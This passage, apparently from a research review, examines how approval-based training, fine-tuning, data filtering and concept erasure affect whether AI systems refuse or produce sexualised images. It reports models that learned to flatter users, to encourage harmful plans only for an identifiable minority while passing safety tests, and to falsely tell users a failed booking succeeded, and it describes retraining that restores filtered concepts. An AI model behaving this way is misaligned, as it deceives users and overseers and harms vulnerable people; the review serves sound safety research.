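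This is the best evidence that training on users' approval weakens refusals in a real product. It also shows that a developer can limit the loss of safety, since the safety reward kept it small enough for Han and colleagues to describe safety as maintained overall. The safety score covers harmful requests in general and doesn't measure sexual ones separately.

The heart-trained versions changed most visibly in tone. They became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Saying goodbye didn't make the answers any better, but training reinforced it because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the third version sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished talking.

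A separate user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), supports the explanation that people dislike refusals. Of the responses tested, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. When participants judged whether the chatbot had behaved ethically, the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in their answers, while the user's intent explained about 0.04%. A thumbs-down on a refusal therefore mostly reflects how the refusal felt and is almost no evidence of whether the request should have been refused.

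### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

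User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automatic test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. A company that uses approval both to train a model and to check the result is unlikely to notice behaviour that users like but shouldn't get.

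The episode shows that the problem can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Its account describes flattery and bad advice, but does not report that the model had become more willing to produce forbidden pictures.

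### Simulated users who reward harm

Most people who leave a heart or a thumbs-up are not rewarding anything harmful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some of them are. The study used language models in place of users because such an experiment on real people would be hard to justify.

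The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Simulated users talked to the model and rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this for several rounds. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs again, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The original model had almost always answered responsibly, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, and in some cases giving advice on how to do them. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

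Williams and colleagues then made the first setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model.

This result is more relevant to sexualised images than the studies of flattery are. People who want a sexualised picture of a classmate are also a small minority who would reward an answer that most users would condemn. The model could identify them from the request alone. Average satisfaction would hardly change if the assistant began to fulfil their requests.

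The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead.

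The main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify and serve such users if they exist, but not how common they are. Their choice may also help explain why the outcome was so much worse than at Meta, where people mostly gave hearts to friendly conversation and training included a separate reward for safety throughout. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

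### Refusals that fade without any ratings

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody rates its answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model, both of which normally refused harmful requests, on public collections of everyday instructions and good answers. Both models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals weakened by different amounts for different types of harm, so a developer could not tell from an average how refusals of sexual requests had changed.

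*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that refuse almost every harmful request in a standard test until someone fine-tunes them on data containing neither harmful material nor examples of refusal. It proposes that the fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. This would explain why refusals are so easily lost and why developers can restore them.

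These findings suggest that a developer who trains an assistant to be more useful, but forgets to include refusals in the training, may make it less likely to refuse, even if users' ratings play no part. So if an assistant becomes more compliant after training on ratings, the cause might be the ratings or additional training of any kind. Meta's experiment avoids this confusion because its three versions were trained the same way except for the weight given to hearts.

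### How people's choices train an image model

Reward models for pictures work much like those for text, except that they score a picture against its description. The score depends on who chose the preferred pictures and what they were looking for.

For *ImageReward* (2023), trained annotators sorted descriptions written by real users and marked the problematic ones. They then rated each picture on how well it matched the description, how realistic it was and whether it was harmless, and ranked the pictures by preference. After two months the project had 136,892 pairs of compared pictures from 8,878 descriptions.

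*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) let visitors to a website type in whatever they wanted, then click on whichever of two pictures they preferred. This produced more than half a million choices and PickScore, now one of the most widely used reward models. The organisers removed users who made sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, but many requests for such images got through. An audit, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), found requests in the data for sexually explicit material and child nudity. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the audit showed that the collection contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

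A developer can use a reward model to score an image model's pictures during training, or can train directly on people's choices between pictures. A common direct method is Diffusion-DPO, which adapts a method that Rafailov and colleagues devised for text. It adds noise to a preferred picture and a rejected one, then trains the network to get better at removing noise from the preferred picture relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original network. This makes the network more likely to draw pictures like the preferred one.

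Developers now work with far more user choices. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million public votes between pictures from more than 100 image models. The team uses it with PickScore, so choices from the 2023 website still influence new models. Other parts of the reward favour pictures that contain everything requested and penalise unwanted additions. That penalty might discourage unrequested nudity, but it does not discourage nudity the user requested.

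### Whether image rewards favour sexualised pictures

Several teams have measured the effect of training on user approval and found effects in the same direction, but of very different sizes. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) reports the results of training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the choices from Pick-a-Pic. An automatic checker labelled pictures as NSFW ("not safe for work", a loose category made up largely of sexual material).

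| Descriptions used in the test | Before training | After Diffusion-KTO | After Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Pick-a-Pic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| From a safer collection | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Diffusion-KTO is a related method that learns from individual likes and dislikes instead of paired comparisons. The increases are small in absolute terms, at most 14 extra pictures in a thousand, though for Diffusion-DPO the relative increase is roughly a third.

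The source of the choices seems to matter. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) compared fine-tuning with PickScore and with HPSv2, a reward model whose makers had first cleaned up many of the descriptions. PickScore led to more NSFW pictures, even when the description contained nothing sexual. It also led to better-looking pictures, which helps explain why developers keep using it. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) introduced a newer training method and also used Pick-a-Pic, to allow a fair comparison with earlier results. It recommends removing the sexual material from such collections in future.

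Abdel Magid and colleagues found a much larger effect with a different method. They searched for starting noise that would produce a picture the reward model scored highly, without changing the image models' weights. The prompts were ordinary, such as a woman riding a bike or a man eating a pizza. With PickScore as the reward model, the search raised the share of pictures flagged as NSFW by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. Some of the women were now shown without clothes or in sexualised poses.

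The classifier in that study had four levels, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest as NSFW, so the figures include mild cases. The search shows which pictures PickScore scores highest among those a model can already produce, and training with PickScore may not change a model's output nearly as much. But because the weights never changed, the experiment shows that these models could already produce sexualised pictures from innocent descriptions, with the reward model used only to select them.

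A preference for good looks may be part of the explanation. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank pictures of faces by quality. People ranked faces higher if they found them attractive, even when both were real photographs, and this effect was stronger when the instructions mentioned aesthetic preference. The researchers then altered 40 features of faces one at a time. Attractiveness was most closely linked to a higher score in four of the five preference models they tested, including PickScore. In ImageReward, whose annotators had also rated harmlessness, it came fourth.

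However, attractive faces are not sexualised images, and Mannering and colleagues did not measure sexual content. They also cite a study in which descriptions with unflattering words about looks were more likely to produce explicit pictures, which does not fit a simple link between beauty and sexualisation.

### From flattery to forbidden pictures

The measurements show that people somewhat prefer agreement and dislike refusals, that a reward built from their reactions can lower a chatbot's safety scores, and that PickScore favours sexualised pictures of women. The claim that training on approval makes an assistant more willing to undress a real person in an image on request is an inference.

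A model's tendency to flatter users is an imperfect guide to whether it will produce sexualised images. Praising a bad business plan is a misjudgement about what to tell the user, while undressing a stranger in an image means following an instruction that harms someone else. Training can make one behaviour more likely and the other less likely, because developers usually use a separate reward for examples of forbidden requests. Preference training can also teach refusal, as it did for Bai and colleagues, so an assistant could flatter every user and still refuse all sexual requests.

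None of the image experiments tested whether a model would undress a real person in a photograph when asked. They show models failing to follow the description by adding sexual content nobody asked for, whereas in most of the abuse at issue the model follows the description exactly. Some developers reward models for leaving unchanged the parts of a photograph they weren't asked to edit. That reward could discourage unrequested undressing without discouraging undressing that a user requests.

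The experiment by Williams and colleagues is the strongest evidence for the inference, because users' ratings overcame safety training that was already in place. Meta found a milder effect in the same direction in a real product. Together, these results make it likely that training on users' approval weakens refusals of sexual requests unless something else in the training rewards those refusals. They give no basis for estimating the size of the effect.

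Training on user approval may also be unnecessary to explain why some systems produce sexualised images. If a separate image generator attempts every description it receives, removing users' ratings from the training would not teach it to refuse.

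## Experiments that leave material out of the training data

Leaving sexualised images out of the training data could stop an image generator from producing them, even if it never refuses a request. The method fails if the filter misses too many of these images or if the model can produce them by combining what it learned from the remaining ones. Two teams have measured both problems by training the same image model several times on different data.

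### Finding the pictures to remove

Creţu and colleagues asked whether a developer can stop a model from producing CSAM by removing every picture of a child from its training data. They chose to remove images of children rather than sexual content because a child can be defined more clearly, as a person under 18. Sexually explicit conduct is so hard to define that they doubted anyone could build an effective filter for it. They counted drawings, statues and partial views of a child's body as pictures of children, since a model can learn a child's proportions from any of these.

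Checking billions of pictures by hand would be too expensive, so the team compared more than 20 automatic detectors on about 10,000 labelled pictures of people. The best detector that read only the captions found 58.8% of the pictures with children, and the best one that looked only at the pictures found 87.9%. A combination that used the picture, the caption and a long list of words for children found 93.9%. But it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and these made up nearly two thirds of all the pictures it flagged. Crude word matching caused some of these false alarms, for example by finding "brat" inside "celebration".

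The team used this filter on two public collections. It removed 27.2% of the 2.3 million captioned web pictures in CC3M but left at least 9,800 pictures of children. The second collection, LAION-Face, has 34 million pictures in which software had detected a face. A better detector existed, but at 7.5 seconds per picture it would have cost too much to run on that collection. The cheaper filter found 87.3% of the children there and left about 519,000 pictures of them. Commercial training sets can contain billions of pictures, and at that scale even the best detector would leave millions of pictures of children.

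### How many attempts a filtered model takes

Researchers cannot lawfully produce CSAM to test a filter, so Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses instead, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the pictures. As is usual, they trained only the image-generating network and used a ready-made text encoder.

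The team then asked the models for pictures of children wearing glasses, and 1,135 people recruited online judged the results. A picture counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses.

Let r be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore

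1 − (1 − r)^n

The team reports the smallest n that brings this chance to 95%. With simple descriptions, the filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts. This implies that r is at least 22.1% (0.779^12 is about 0.05) and below 23.8%, since 11 attempts were not enough. So more than a fifth of the judgements on this model's pictures still found a child wearing glasses. The filtered LAION-Face model needed 9 attempts, which puts r between 28% and 31%.

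| Model | Attempts for a 95% chance, CC3M | Attempts for a 95% chance, LAION-Face | Average age of the child, CC3M | Average age of the child, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, simple descriptions | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated search for wording | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further | Baseline + 1 | Baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

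The ages are the raters' estimates, for successful pictures only. The filter clearly had an effect, since the children in the pictures looked seven or eight years older. The legal line is 18, so a picture of someone who looks 15 would still count as a picture of a child. But raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child, and they probably disagreed more about teenagers than about toddlers, so some of the filtered models' successes may be pictures that other people would take for young adults.

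The formula also shows how rare success would have to be for a filter alone to protect anyone. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a minimum time that a determined user should need to succeed, such as 20 years. If making and checking a picture takes five seconds, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts, so r would have to be about one in 42 million, far lower than it was for the filtered models.

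A company that keeps its weights private has other protections, and their effect multiplies with the filter's. If r is 23% and the company's checks independently stop 95% of the successful pictures, the chance of success per attempt drops to 1.15%, and a user needs about 260 attempts instead of 12. That many blocked requests should be easier to notice, although the team warns that small barriers may not deter people who are willing to break the law.

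Glasses are an imperfect substitute. Many adults in any image collection wear them, and the children in the test pictures were clothed and mostly showed their faces. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's ability to produce it may differ. Their test also removed only one of the two elements being combined. A developer who filtered out both children and explicit pictures would leave the model less to combine, but nobody has measured how much that would help.

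### Teaching the concept back

Creţu and colleagues then gave the filtered models a short round of training on pictures of children, which anyone can do with an open-weight model, and this removed almost all the protection. The CC3M model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the LAION-Face model needed the same number. Only the age difference partly remained. With other features of the pictures held constant, the children still looked 2.6 years older with one model and 3.3 years older with the other.

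The team also adapted the models to three child actors who had become known after the datasets were compiled. Filtering made no significant difference to whether the pictures resembled the child or showed glasses. The test was small, with five raters and ten pictures per child and model, because the researchers thought it wrong to show such pictures to outsiders. Still, one would expect this result when the user supplies the likeness.

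The pictures that the filter missed might explain all of these results. To test what a perfect filter would do, the team chose something that could not have been in the model's training data: Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training it. The model failed to draw Sprigatito when asked for it by name, and also when given 20 descriptions of its appearance, each tried five times. After further training on pictures of the character, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

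"Gatito" is Spanish for "kitten", and the name might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. The model learned to draw the character under the new name but could not reliably add glasses until the further training included the text encoder. It then succeeded 85 times in 100.

For a closed-weight model, this test is more encouraging than the one with children. Leaving the character out worked when the data contained no examples of it and users could not change the weights. But Sprigatito has a distinctive invented design, whereas a child looks much like a small adult, so a model trained on millions of adults has already learned much of what a child looks like. A nude adult is probably harder to exclude than Sprigatito but easier than a child.

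The test gives little reassurance that filtering protects an open-weight model. Creţu and colleagues propose that a good defence should make restoring a concept about as much work as training the model from scratch, and neither the automatic filter nor the perfect one came close to that standard.

### What else went missing

To check whether the filter had removed only children, Creţu and colleagues had every model generate 50 pictures of each of three concepts that often appear alongside children.

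| Request | Filtered CC3M model | Filtered LAION-Face model |
|---|---|---|
| "playground" | No significant change | Much less recognisable, by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale |
| "mother" | More recognisable as a woman; looked 12.5 years older | Looked 8.8 years older; more often a painting or a doll |
| "woman" | No significant change | Same age; more often a painting or a doll |

Performance on playgrounds probably fell with LAION-Face because every picture in it shows a face, and the faces in playground pictures usually belong to children. Removing pictures of children therefore also removed most pictures of playgrounds. More than half the pictures in CC3M have no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained. Mothers may have become easier to recognise because fewer of them shared the picture with a child.

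False alarms, which removed many pictures without children, could have caused these changes. So the team trained two more models with filters that made fewer false alarms, but both filters still did some damage. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer more likely to appear as paintings. On CC3M, however, playgrounds became significantly less recognisable and mothers more often looked like paintings or dolls.

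A standard quality score, which compares a model's pictures with real ones, did not reflect the worst of this damage. The filtered LAION-Face model scored about the same as the unfiltered one on four sets of test pictures, even though the filtered model could hardly draw a playground. The geometry of related concepts predicts this pattern.

OpenAI tried a far more drastic filter for a model called GLIDE, removing all people from the training data of one version. Creţu and colleagues recount that its developers could not then get the model to draw any person, harmful or harmless. *GLIDE* (2021) shows that the filtered model also drew unrelated images, such as an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, less faithfully than a comparison model, and suggests that its smaller training set was the cause. Leaving material out of the data can therefore remove the ability to make sexualised images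 of people, provided the developer gives up pictures of people altogether, but no company could sell the resulting model as a general image-making assistant.

### Varying the share of harmful pictures

Developers are more likely to remove sexual pictures from the training data than to remove all pictures of people. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested something close to this by training one text-to-image model on collections that contained different shares of harmful pictures. They started with almost 8 million pictures made by other image models. A safety classifier marked 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories include nudity and sexual content, but also weapons, violence and disasters.

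The researchers trained one model on the full collection and another on the collection without the unsafe pictures. For two more models, they repeated unsafe pictures until these made up 5% of the data for one and 9.6% for the other. They then gave each model 10,000 descriptions and used the classifier to judge the resulting pictures. Of these descriptions, 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were likely to draw out harmful pictures. The adversarial descriptions included 1,000 for each heading.

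| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of all output | After harmless descriptions | After adversarial descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. Raising the unsafe share of the training pictures from zero to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Three other classifiers gave quite different rates, between 9% and 19% for the model with the cleanest data, but that model had the lowest rate on all three.

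Given harmless descriptions, all four models produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, roughly the classifier's own error rate. The unsafe training pictures improved the model's ability to draw harmful things when asked, but did not make it sexualise people at random. By contrast, the reward model PickScore favoured sexualised pictures even for ordinary descriptions of women.

Training runs vary by chance, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the two most important conditions with five training runs each. The average was 17.7% for the clean data and 21.8% for the original data, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The size of the variation is less certain than the gap between the averages, because the first row and first column in each condition's grid of results contain the same five numbers, which looks like a copying error.

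### Share or number

A developer needs to know whether unsafe output depends on the number of missed pictures or on their share of the data. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a smaller collection of one million, which raised their share from 1.2% to 9.6%. Unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, almost exactly the rate for the large collection with a 9.6% share. When they cut the collection to one million pictures but kept the share at 1.2%, leaving about 12,000 unsafe ones, the rate was 21.5%, not significantly different from the original 20.6%.

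Repetition is part of the explanation. Every model trained on 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats, so each picture was used about 3 times when the collection held 8 million and about 26 times when it held one million. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures therefore made up eight times as much of the training with the smaller collection. To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, the team trained another model for twice as long with a 0.6% share of unsafe pictures. This doubled the number of times the model was shown unsafe pictures, but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. This was a single run, but it supports the view that share matters most.

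This affects how to interpret the experiment that filtered out pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues found that the LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts than the CC3M model and took this as a sign that filters protect larger collections less well. But by their estimates, children also appeared in a larger share of the pictures left after filtering, about 2% for LAION-Face and 0.6% for CC3M. If the share is what matters, a filter that catches 94% of the children might work as well on billions of pictures as on millions. Neither team trained on billions, so this is untested.

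The rule did not hold for very small collections. With 100,000 pictures, 1.2% of them unsafe, 23.5% of the model's output was unsafe, significantly more than with the full collection. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety made the whole model worse. They did not train a model on 100,000 clean pictures, so it is unclear how much of the 23.5% came from the 1,200 unsafe ones.

### Unsafe output from clean data

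The most surprising result in the experiment is the 16.6% from a model whose training data contained no pictures that the classifier flagged as unsafe. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed this figure mainly to the text encoder, which had learned about harmful things from its own web training data. Changing the encoder lowered the figure to 14.7% with ordinary CLIP and to 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn associations with unsafe content.

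In the revised version, the team tested the explanation more directly and found it incomplete. They took the average difference between the encoder's outputs for 400 harmful and 400 harmless descriptions as the direction for "unsafe", and erased that direction by subtraction before the model started generating the image. The rate was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference small enough to be chance, so the erasure did not lower the floor. Whatever the encoder contributes is therefore not confined to one direction that can be removed.

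The classifier might also have missed unsafe pictures in the clean data. So the researchers kept only pictures that all four classifiers passed, discarding another 14.7%, but the floor fell only to 13.6%. They then trained a model on 1.5 million real pictures from the web, filtered in the original way, and the floor rose to 23.1%. The AI-generated training pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the floor. The remaining explanation is that the model combines harmless parts into unsafe pictures. The experiments support this by ruling out alternatives, but they do not show the network doing it.

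Luck also played a large part. When the team ran 256 descriptions 16 times each, 57% never led to an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and the rest did so only sometimes. These differences between descriptions are a reason for caution with the attempt formula. An average r of 16% suggests that 18 attempts give a 95% chance of success, but a user who kept repeating one of the 57% might never succeed, and a user with one of the 2% would need only one attempt.

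Further training on safe pictures increased the models' unsafe output. The researchers trained all their models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe, a step developers often take to improve the look of a model's output. Unsafe output from the model with clean data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which was higher than the level for the model with the original data before this step. For the model with the highest unsafe share, it rose from 26.4% to 32.2%, so filtering still gave some advantage. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models became more capable and realistic in general, including at producing unwanted content. Harmless fine-tuning can also make chatbots lose their refusals, but that would not explain the rise here, because these image models had no refusals in the first place.

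### Nudity by itself

The overall rates combine nudity with guns and car crashes, so they are a poor measure of sexualised images. Friedrich and colleagues also report the results for each category separately.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Output showing nudity | Output with other sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.71% | 2.39% |
| 1.2% | 4.54% | 3.20% |
| 5% | 5.06% | 3.70% |
| 9.6% | 5.07% | 3.88% |

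These are shares of all 10,000 pictures, of which only 1,000 came from descriptions aimed at nudity. Even if every nude picture was among those 1,000, at most 27% of them showed nudity for the model trained on clean data, and at most 45% for the model trained on the original data.

Removing the unsafe pictures from the original data cut nudity by 40% and other sexual content by 25%, compared with 19% for unsafe output as a whole. Nudity and other sexual content also tracked the share of unsafe pictures in the data more closely than any other category did, while hate and self-harm showed no clear connection with it. This is probably because a model must have been trained on certain content to draw a naked body, whereas a hateful picture can be made of ordinary objects arranged in a hateful way.

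Nude pictures made up only about a third of one percent of the original data, yet that was enough to produce nearly four fifths of the increase in nudity across the whole experiment. Reducing a large share of nude pictures to a small one therefore achieves little, because most of the benefit comes from removing the last few, which are the ones an imperfect filter misses.

Released models also show a different trend for nudity than for other harms. Friedrich and colleagues gave the same descriptions to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe share of the output rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release, while the share containing nudity stayed flat. They think this fits with developers filtering sexual material and paying less attention to other unsafe material, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it.

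Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. Scores for realism, agreement with the description and how much people would like the picture all stayed within a narrow range. But these were average scores on everyday scenes, and the filtered LAION-Face model also passed a test based on averages while failing at playgrounds. Friedrich and colleagues did not examine subjects related to nudity, such as swimwear, life drawing or medical illustration, so their result does not show that the model could still depict these as well after filtering.

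The experiment has other limits as evidence about sexualised images. Most of the training pictures came from other image models, whose makers may have filtered their own data. Nine tenths of the descriptions invited harmful pictures, although many came from websites where people share what they actually ask for. The experiment did not test legally defined CSAM, non-consensual imagery or the editing of a real person's photograph. A classifier for nudity would also fail to flag many of the bikini pictures in the Grok case.

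### Leaving material out of text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes how language models changed when researchers removed toxic text, such as insults and slurs, from two large collections of training data. In one collection, a filter that discarded about 9% of the text reduced the model's tendency to write toxic text by about 18%, averaged over three measures. The model's ability to recognise toxic text fell by only about 1%. An image-making assistant would similarly need to become less able to produce sexual images while still recognising sexual requests, because its conversational model has to recognise them to refuse them.

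*Deep Ignorance* (2025) states a stronger result in its title, that filtering the training text "Builds Tamper-Resistant Safeguards into Open-Weight LLMs" (large language models). Tampering here means further training to restore the missing knowledge. Filtering did not prevent this when Creţu and colleagues filtered pictures instead of text.

No published experiment seems to have compared the two cases directly, so any explanation has to be inferred from their differences. One difference is how much the model has to relearn. Specialist knowledge consists of many separate facts, and learning one gives little help with the next. The materials for *Deep Ignorance* include instructions for turning scientific documents into exams on "technical knowledge that is likely to be unique to the document", which a model cannot work out from general reading. Sprigatito, by contrast, is one character with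 one appearance, and the model could already draw a cat's body, fur and the colours. Further training only had to link the name to a new combination of them.

The tests also differ in how much error they tolerate. An exam question has one right answer, and someone who wants to use technical knowledge needs many right answers in a row. A picture only has to look right to a viewer, so small errors do little harm. Because the user can throw away the failures, even a weak ability to draw something becomes useful after a dozen attempts. A dozen different answers to a technical question are of little use to someone who cannot tell which is correct.

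Drawing naked adults probably resembles the character more than the specialist knowledge, because clothed photographs already teach a model about faces, skin, poses and light, and leave out only a fairly small set of visual details. If this is right, filtering would make explicit pictures harder to get from a closed-weight model but would not keep them out of an open-weight one for long. This explanation is an untested guess. Researchers could test it by removing several kinds of material from a single model's training data and counting how many examples the model needs to relearn each.

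Filtering may make later safety work harder. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes language models trained with increasing amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it wrote more toxic text at first, but they were better at recognising it, and their internal features for toxicity were less entangled with other features. Methods for suppressing toxicity after training then worked better on them, though too much toxic text could reverse the benefit. If the same held for pictures, a model trained on some nudity might represent it separately enough for a developer to remove it cleanly afterwards, while a model trained on almost none might not separate it from skin, swimwear and bodies in general. The study covered only toxicity in text and recommends testing other kinds of content. A model trained on nudity can also draw it from the start, so preventing such images would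 depend on how well the later removal works.

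## Experiments that remove a concept from a trained model

A developer who cannot filter the training pictures well enough can try to remove an unwanted concept from the finished model, which is called concept erasure. Researchers still compare new methods with ESD ("Erasing Stable Diffusion"), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023 in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs only a word for the concept and no pictures of it, which helps when possessing the pictures would be illegal.

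### Training a model away from a word

As *CRCE* (2025) explains, ESD works with two copies of the model. One stays frozen while the other goes through further training. Both receive the same half-finished, noisy picture. The frozen copy predicts the noise in it twice, once for the unwanted word and once for an empty description, and the difference between the two predictions is what the word contributes. The developer then sets a target on the opposite side of the empty prediction:

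target = prediction for nothing − η × (prediction for the word − prediction for nothing)

The second copy trains until its own prediction for the word is close to this target. The number η sets the strength. Suppose for one number in the grid the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with no word and 0.5 with "nudity". The word adds 0.3, so the target is −0.1 at a strength of 1 and −0.7 at a strength of 3. At a strength of 0, the word would lose its meaning. At higher strengths, the word pushes the picture away from its old meaning.

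*FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes two variants of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the drawing network takes in the description, so its effect depends on the user's wording. This makes it suitable for removing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers, and its inventors intended it for concepts such as nudity that should disappear whatever the user types. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) questions whether removing nudity requires changing those other layers. It suggests that the training target may be the problem instead, because several methods that steered away from a concept had trouble reducing nudity far enough.

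Another weakness is that one word does not cover a whole concept. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ESD to erase "nudity" and measured how far the model's predictions moved for that word and four related ones. They moved a good deal for "nudity" and its nearest synonym, but little for the other three. The edited model still produced nudity about 20% of the time on a set of prompts that had always produced it before. The rate fell to about 6% when the researchers replaced the fixed word in the target with one they adjusted during training to represent the centre of the concept.

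### Editing the weights directly

Other methods calculate the new weights from a formula, without a training run. The best known is Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, which Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, describe and build on. It edits the cross-attention weights that translate words into a form the drawing network can use. The developer picks a replacement for the unwanted concept, for example "clothed person" for "naked person", and a list of concepts to keep. UCE then finds the weights that minimise

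error for the erased concept + λ₁ × (error for the kept concepts) + λ₂ × (total change in the weights)

The first error is the squared distance between the new weights' output for the unwanted words and the old weights' output for the replacement. The second measures how far the output for the kept concepts has changed. Because every term is a squared distance, the best weights can be found in a single calculation.

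An extreme example with only one weight shows why the result is a compromise. The weight starts at 1. The unwanted word has the value 1, its replacement has the value 0, and a neighbouring word that should stay unchanged has the value 0.6. With λ₁ at 1 and λ₂ at 0, the best new weight is 0.26, so the unwanted word keeps 26% of its effect and the neighbour loses 74%. Raising λ₁ to 10 reduces the neighbour's loss to 22%, but the unwanted word then keeps 78% of its effect. A real model has millions of weights and can do better wherever the two words differ in other respects.

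Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, replace the compromise with a rule that allows changes only in directions the kept concepts hardly use. They estimate these directions from the captions of everyday photographs. The rule is strict in the early layers, which handle edges and textures, and looser in the deep layers, which handle meaning. They chose this mixture because a uniform rule did worse. With the strict rule everywhere, their nudity test still found 178 exposed body parts. With the loose rule everywhere, it found 54, but the quality of ordinary pictures fell noticeably.

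### Steering each picture as it forms

The other main kind of method leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes each time it generates an image. The simplest version gives the model a list of words to steer away from. SAFREE, a more elaborate method, removes the harmful part of the encoded description before generation starts.

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, steer only part of the picture. At each step, their method compares the direction the picture is developing in with the direction for the unwanted concept. If the two are similar enough, it identifies the regions involved and pushes them from "naked body" towards "clothed person".

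A developer can add or drop concepts in such a system without retraining. But as Novello and Tonello point out, people who have the weights can get around a safeguard that acts only during generation. Steering therefore suits a closed-weight service better than a model that anyone can download.

### What the nudity scores count

Most studies measure success by running NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, on pictures made from a fixed set of prompts. A common set is I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures.

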